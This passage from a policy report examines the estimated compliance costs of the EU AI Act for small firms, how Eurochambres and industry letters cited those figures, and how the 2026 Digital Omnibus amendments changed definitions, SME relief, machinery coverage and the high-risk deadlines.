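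He was right about the omissions. Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal and consultancy fees because these vary so much between firms, although a start-up association told them that small companies buy such advice more often than large ones. They also left out the cost of delay while a product waits for certification. Some companies said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. In the researchers' model, that would lower the law's estimated cost, because a firm that abandons a product has no compliance costs. A low total could therefore mean either that compliance is easy or that firms have abandoned products.

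The hourly wage affects the cost of quality management more than the cost of the five requirements. At €64 an hour, the cost of the requirements would rise from €29,277 to about €40,000, if the other items stayed the same. The yearly running costs of a quality management system would rise from €71,400 to €133,800.

Some of Voss's numbers are less careful. He wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", although that figure is the top of the study's range. He calculated that this would take 40% of the profits of an average European SME, with a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €1 million. But a firm with €1 million in profit has several times the average value added that the Commission reported. Voss also wrote that the Scrutiny Board had rejected the AI Act because it predicted high costs. In fact, the Board had rejected the impact assessment and complained that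 the costs were unclear.

### The figures Eurochambres signed

The March 2026 letter from DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry association, contains the only cost figures for the AI Act that have come to light under Eurochambres' name, all taken from other sources. Citing "the Commission's own analysis", the signatories wrote that an SME developing a high-risk system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. They also cited an estimate of €600,000 in initial costs from a 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute.

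The €319,000 is the top of the right-hand column in the example above. It comes from the supporting study and applies to a firm with 50 employees, one product and no quality management system. It includes €71,400 in first-year running costs, so it isn't purely a start-up cost. A day after the letter, DIGITALEUROPE's director general described the source more accurately in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), which gave a figure of €320,000 for a company of 50 workers and cited the supporting study.

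Both texts were mainly about manufacturers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. Many of these companies already have a quality management system. The Commission assumed that firms whose products need outside assessment have one, and medical-device experts told the study team that most established companies in their industry do. The left-hand column, with a maximum of €202,000, fits such a manufacturer better.

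The letter gives no source for the figure of €150,000 a year. The running costs in the Commission's study are less than half that, and adding the cost of the five requirements for one system brings the total to only about €101,000. A firm could well spend €150,000 if wages and legal fees were higher, but the study did not estimate that amount.

Bonefeld-Dahl broke the €600,000 down into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. At least half of it recurs every year, so adding another €150,000 a year may count some costs twice. The signatories equated the €600,000 with 30–40% of an SME's profits, which implies annual profits of €1.5 million to €2 million. If the estimate is right, the many small firms that earn far less would lose a larger share of their profits.

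Evidence from companies in 2025 and 2026 consists largely of individual accounts. The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) quoted a mid-sized industrial AI company that had spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" on compliance. A small legal technology firm told the association that it could not study all of the rules and related material, which ran to about a thousand pages. KIBV called these cases representative but did not report how much either company had spent. In March 2026 businesses were still asking for a delay to the high-risk deadlines. Firms could therefore describe their preparations but not the cost of a full year under the rules.

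Bonefeld-Dahl described a case of the kind Voss had in mind. At night, animals kept triggering a factory's safety light barriers and stopping production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, looked at the documentation, testing and monitoring the AI Act would require, and dropped the project. She did not name the company or say what compliance would have cost, so nobody can check whether the law alone made the camera unprofitable.

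The first companies to comply may well pay more than the 2021 estimates suggest, because Renda and colleagues mostly modelled an industry that had already adjusted to the law. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that missing standards, guidance and national authorities could significantly raise costs. Amendments in force since August 2026 simplify documentation, which should lower costs, and ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that this relief now extends to some companies above the SME limit.

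## What became of each point, 2022 to 2026

As of December 2026, no company has to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council postponed these requirements in July 2026, a few days before most of them would have taken effect. When they adopted the law in 2024, they replaced the Commission's definition of AI, exempted some listed uses from the high-risk class and added relief for small firms. They kept the provider's own conformity check almost as the Commission had drafted it.

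### A definition without a list of techniques

The adopted definition of an AI system no longer refers to an annex of techniques. Under *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an AI system is machine-based, operates "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Whether a borderline system meets the definition now depends mainly on the word "infers".

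Lawmakers wanted the Act's definition of an AI system to stay close to the work of international organisations, to give legal certainty and win wide acceptance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*. The OECD had used the definition's phrase about autonomy since 2019. Denmark and BusinessEurope both wanted autonomy in the definition in 2021, but the OECD's earlier wording makes it hard to credit either of them with its inclusion.

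The recital excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. It keeps logic- and knowledge-based approaches that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and it no longer mentions statistical approaches. A CV filter that rejects everyone without a degree because a programmer wrote that rule is therefore probably outside the law, while an expert system that infers a ranking is probably covered. The maker of a fifteen-year-old statistical formula for ranking applicants still can't be sure whether the law applies to it. The Commission has published guidelines on the definition, but they do not bind the courts.

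The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, brought back a list of techniques, this time as codes for the kinds of AI that each notified body may assess. One code covers expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation, so lawmakers evidently still regard some of these older techniques as AI. The Commission can change the codes by delegated act, but this would not bring more software under the law.

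### Listed uses that pose little risk

Annex III still covers eight areas, but a listed use no longer settles the matter. Under Article 6(3), a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
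- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- prepares for an assessment that matters to a listed use.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. The twelve-person company's CV-screening tool would not qualify for the exemption, because it ranks applicants by evaluating their personal data. A tool that only checks whether applicants for a driving job hold a licence probably would.

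The exemption brings the law closer to the classification by actual risk that DIHK, the German chambers' association, wanted in 2021. Classifying this way also means extra work for the provider, which must document its reasoning before selling the system, show it to an authority on request and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form by removing the summary of the provider's reasons. A job applicant can therefore look up which condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

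Credit scoring stayed on the list despite the objection from Small Business Standards. Lawmakers also removed the exemption for small-scale providers that build a scoring system for their own use, so a small lender with its own system is worse off than under the 2021 proposal. However, the Commission may now not only add entries to Annex III but also delete them if the use no longer poses a significant risk and deletion would not lower the overall level of protection.

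### The provider's own check and the buyer's duties

The final Act kept the three steps of internal control. Biometrics is the only Annex III area that can require assessment by a notified body, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026. The Commission kept its power to extend this assessment to the other areas.

Lawmakers softened the requirement for training data, which a small provider has to interpret on its own. The data must now be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", in view of the system's purpose. The company with the CV-screening tool could defend a data set with known gaps if it can explain why it could not fill them.

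Small firms often build on other companies' AI. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. A small firm has little power to hold a large model developer to such an agreement, and the 2024 text set no EU-level fine for a breach. The 2026 amendments added a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

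The AI Act requires some buyers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, a duty that the 2021 proposal did not contain. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A hotel that buys recruitment software does not have to make this assessment.

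The AI literacy duty affects far more chamber members, because it covers everyone who provides AI or uses it professionally, whatever the risk. Since February 2025 they have had to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. The Omnibus reduced this to taking measures to help staff learn, without having to guarantee any specific level of knowledge.

### Relief for small firms

The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly offered small firms advice, access to sandboxes and lower assessment fees. The adopted Act also reduces some of their work by letting SMEs use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The Commission must draw up the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

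Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could also meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. They still had to meet the other requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The company with the CV-screening tool was too large for this relief, but the Omnibus extended it to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises. The company now qualifies unless, for example, a larger firm owns a substantial share of it.

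How much work this saves depends on guidelines in which the Commission must specify the elements a firm can simplify. The 2021 cost study estimated that quality management would be by far the largest expense for such a company, so these guidelines could save it more than the documentation form could.

The 2021 proposal required authorities only to take small providers' interests into account when setting fines. The final Act sets a lower maximum for SMEs. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is the lower of the two, so an SME with a turnover of €1.5 million could be fined at most €45,000.

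The Omnibus extended several of these measures to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff and meet a financial limit. They may use the simplified documentation form, and authorities must apply the lower cap to all their fines except those for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million for breaching the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council argued that growing firms should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. The extension also removes part of the advantage that the smallest firms had over companies with several hundred employees.

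The Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or with other countries. The Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, which leaves a small firm four months to test a product before the Annex III rules apply. The Commission's AI Office may also run an EU sandbox with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps, but only for systems the Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and systems that belong to very large online platforms, and few small firms make either kind.

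### The Digital Omnibus and the current dates

The high-risk rules depended on standards that did not exist. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), written for Parliament's research service. Many countries were also late in setting up their authorities.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would have made the start date of the rules depend on when standards were available. Once the Commission had confirmed that there were enough standards and other support, providers of Annex III systems would have had six months to comply, and makers of regulated products would have had twelve. Without that confirmation, the rules would have applied from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for regulated products.

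Business had reservations about this flexibility. In its *Position paper Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, objected that rules that depend on uncertain standards cannot provide stable conditions. Six months' notice would have been particularly hard for a small firm, which could not afford to prepare fully for a date that might move. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and turned the latest possible dates into fixed ones.

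Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved it on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

| Rules | Date under the 2024 law | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
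| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
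| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates make it certain when firms must comply, but not how. Marcelin reports that the standards bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

A provider that lawfully sold a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption helps a small supplier of a long-established credit-scoring system more than any simplified form would, but it also gives the supplier a reason not to redesign the system, even to make the scores fairer.

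### Objections to the amendments

Lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the annex on product laws, which was Annex II in 2021 and is now Annex I. The AI Act's requirements therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Trade unions criticised these changes.

Ståhl and Romani, two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They describe a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but they point out that standards cannot replace protections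 missing from the law.

Other regulated products also have until August 2028, so the wait comes from the general postponement. The move adds a different risk, because if the Commission is late with its rules for machinery, manufacturers will have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. Those cover some self-learning safety systems but not everything in the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani also worry about any further narrowing of "safety component", the term that decides whether AI in a product is high-risk. The Omnibus already excludes AI used solely for convenience, performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety. But it still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the forklift's brake should remain covered. The factory camera meant to tell people from animals would also count, since its purpose is to protect people.

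Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups consider the EU's wider deregulation drive excessive, while industry finds it too slow. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) agrees with industry that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. Her criticism fits the core requirements for Annex III systems, which the Omnibus left largely intact, but is less accurate for machinery makers or for the small firms that can now simplify their quality management.

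### Eurochambres' statements and the outcome

The AI liability directive that Eurochambres addressed in its 2023 paper was never adopted. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Eurochambres had welcomed the proposal's new rules for businesses harmed by faulty AI. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but still compensates only natural persons, so these businesses have to rely on their contracts and national law.

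The Commission presented the Omnibus with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, which would normally include an SME test. The mandatory SME test that Eurochambres requested in February 2026 would therefore matter even for laws meant to help small firms, such as this one.

Eurochambres addressed the Omnibus in a joint letter that DIGITALEUROPE published in March 2026. The signatories gave cost figures and asked lawmakers to leave AI in already regulated products to the sectoral laws. They also asked for the delay to be put in a separate proposal so that it could pass quickly. As a precedent, they cited the EU's sustainability rules, which Parliament voted to postpone in April 2025, less than two months after the Commission proposed the postponement.

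| Point | 2021 proposal | Eurochambres' request | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI and high risk | List of techniques; fixed list of uses | Clear terms (2023) | Definition based on inference; exemption for some listed uses |
| AI in regulated products | AI requirements added to existing checks for machinery, medical devices and others | Move these sectors to Section B (2026) | Only machinery moved |
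| Start of high-risk rules | 24 months after entry into force | Quick, separate postponement (2026) | Postponed by 16 months for listed uses and 12 for products, as part of the Omnibus |

Medical devices and radio equipment stayed in Section A, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify any cases where a sectoral law already gives equivalent protection, so that firms can skip the matching AI requirement. Radio equipment that needs outside assessment only because of interference or use of the radio spectrum no longer counts as high-risk for that reason.

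None of this shows that Eurochambres caused a change. Almost fifty associations signed the same letter, and the Commission had proposed the postponement four months earlier. Governments also wanted simpler rules. According to EPRS (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, Poland had made simpler digital regulation a priority of its Council presidency by June 2025, with particular attention to SMEs.
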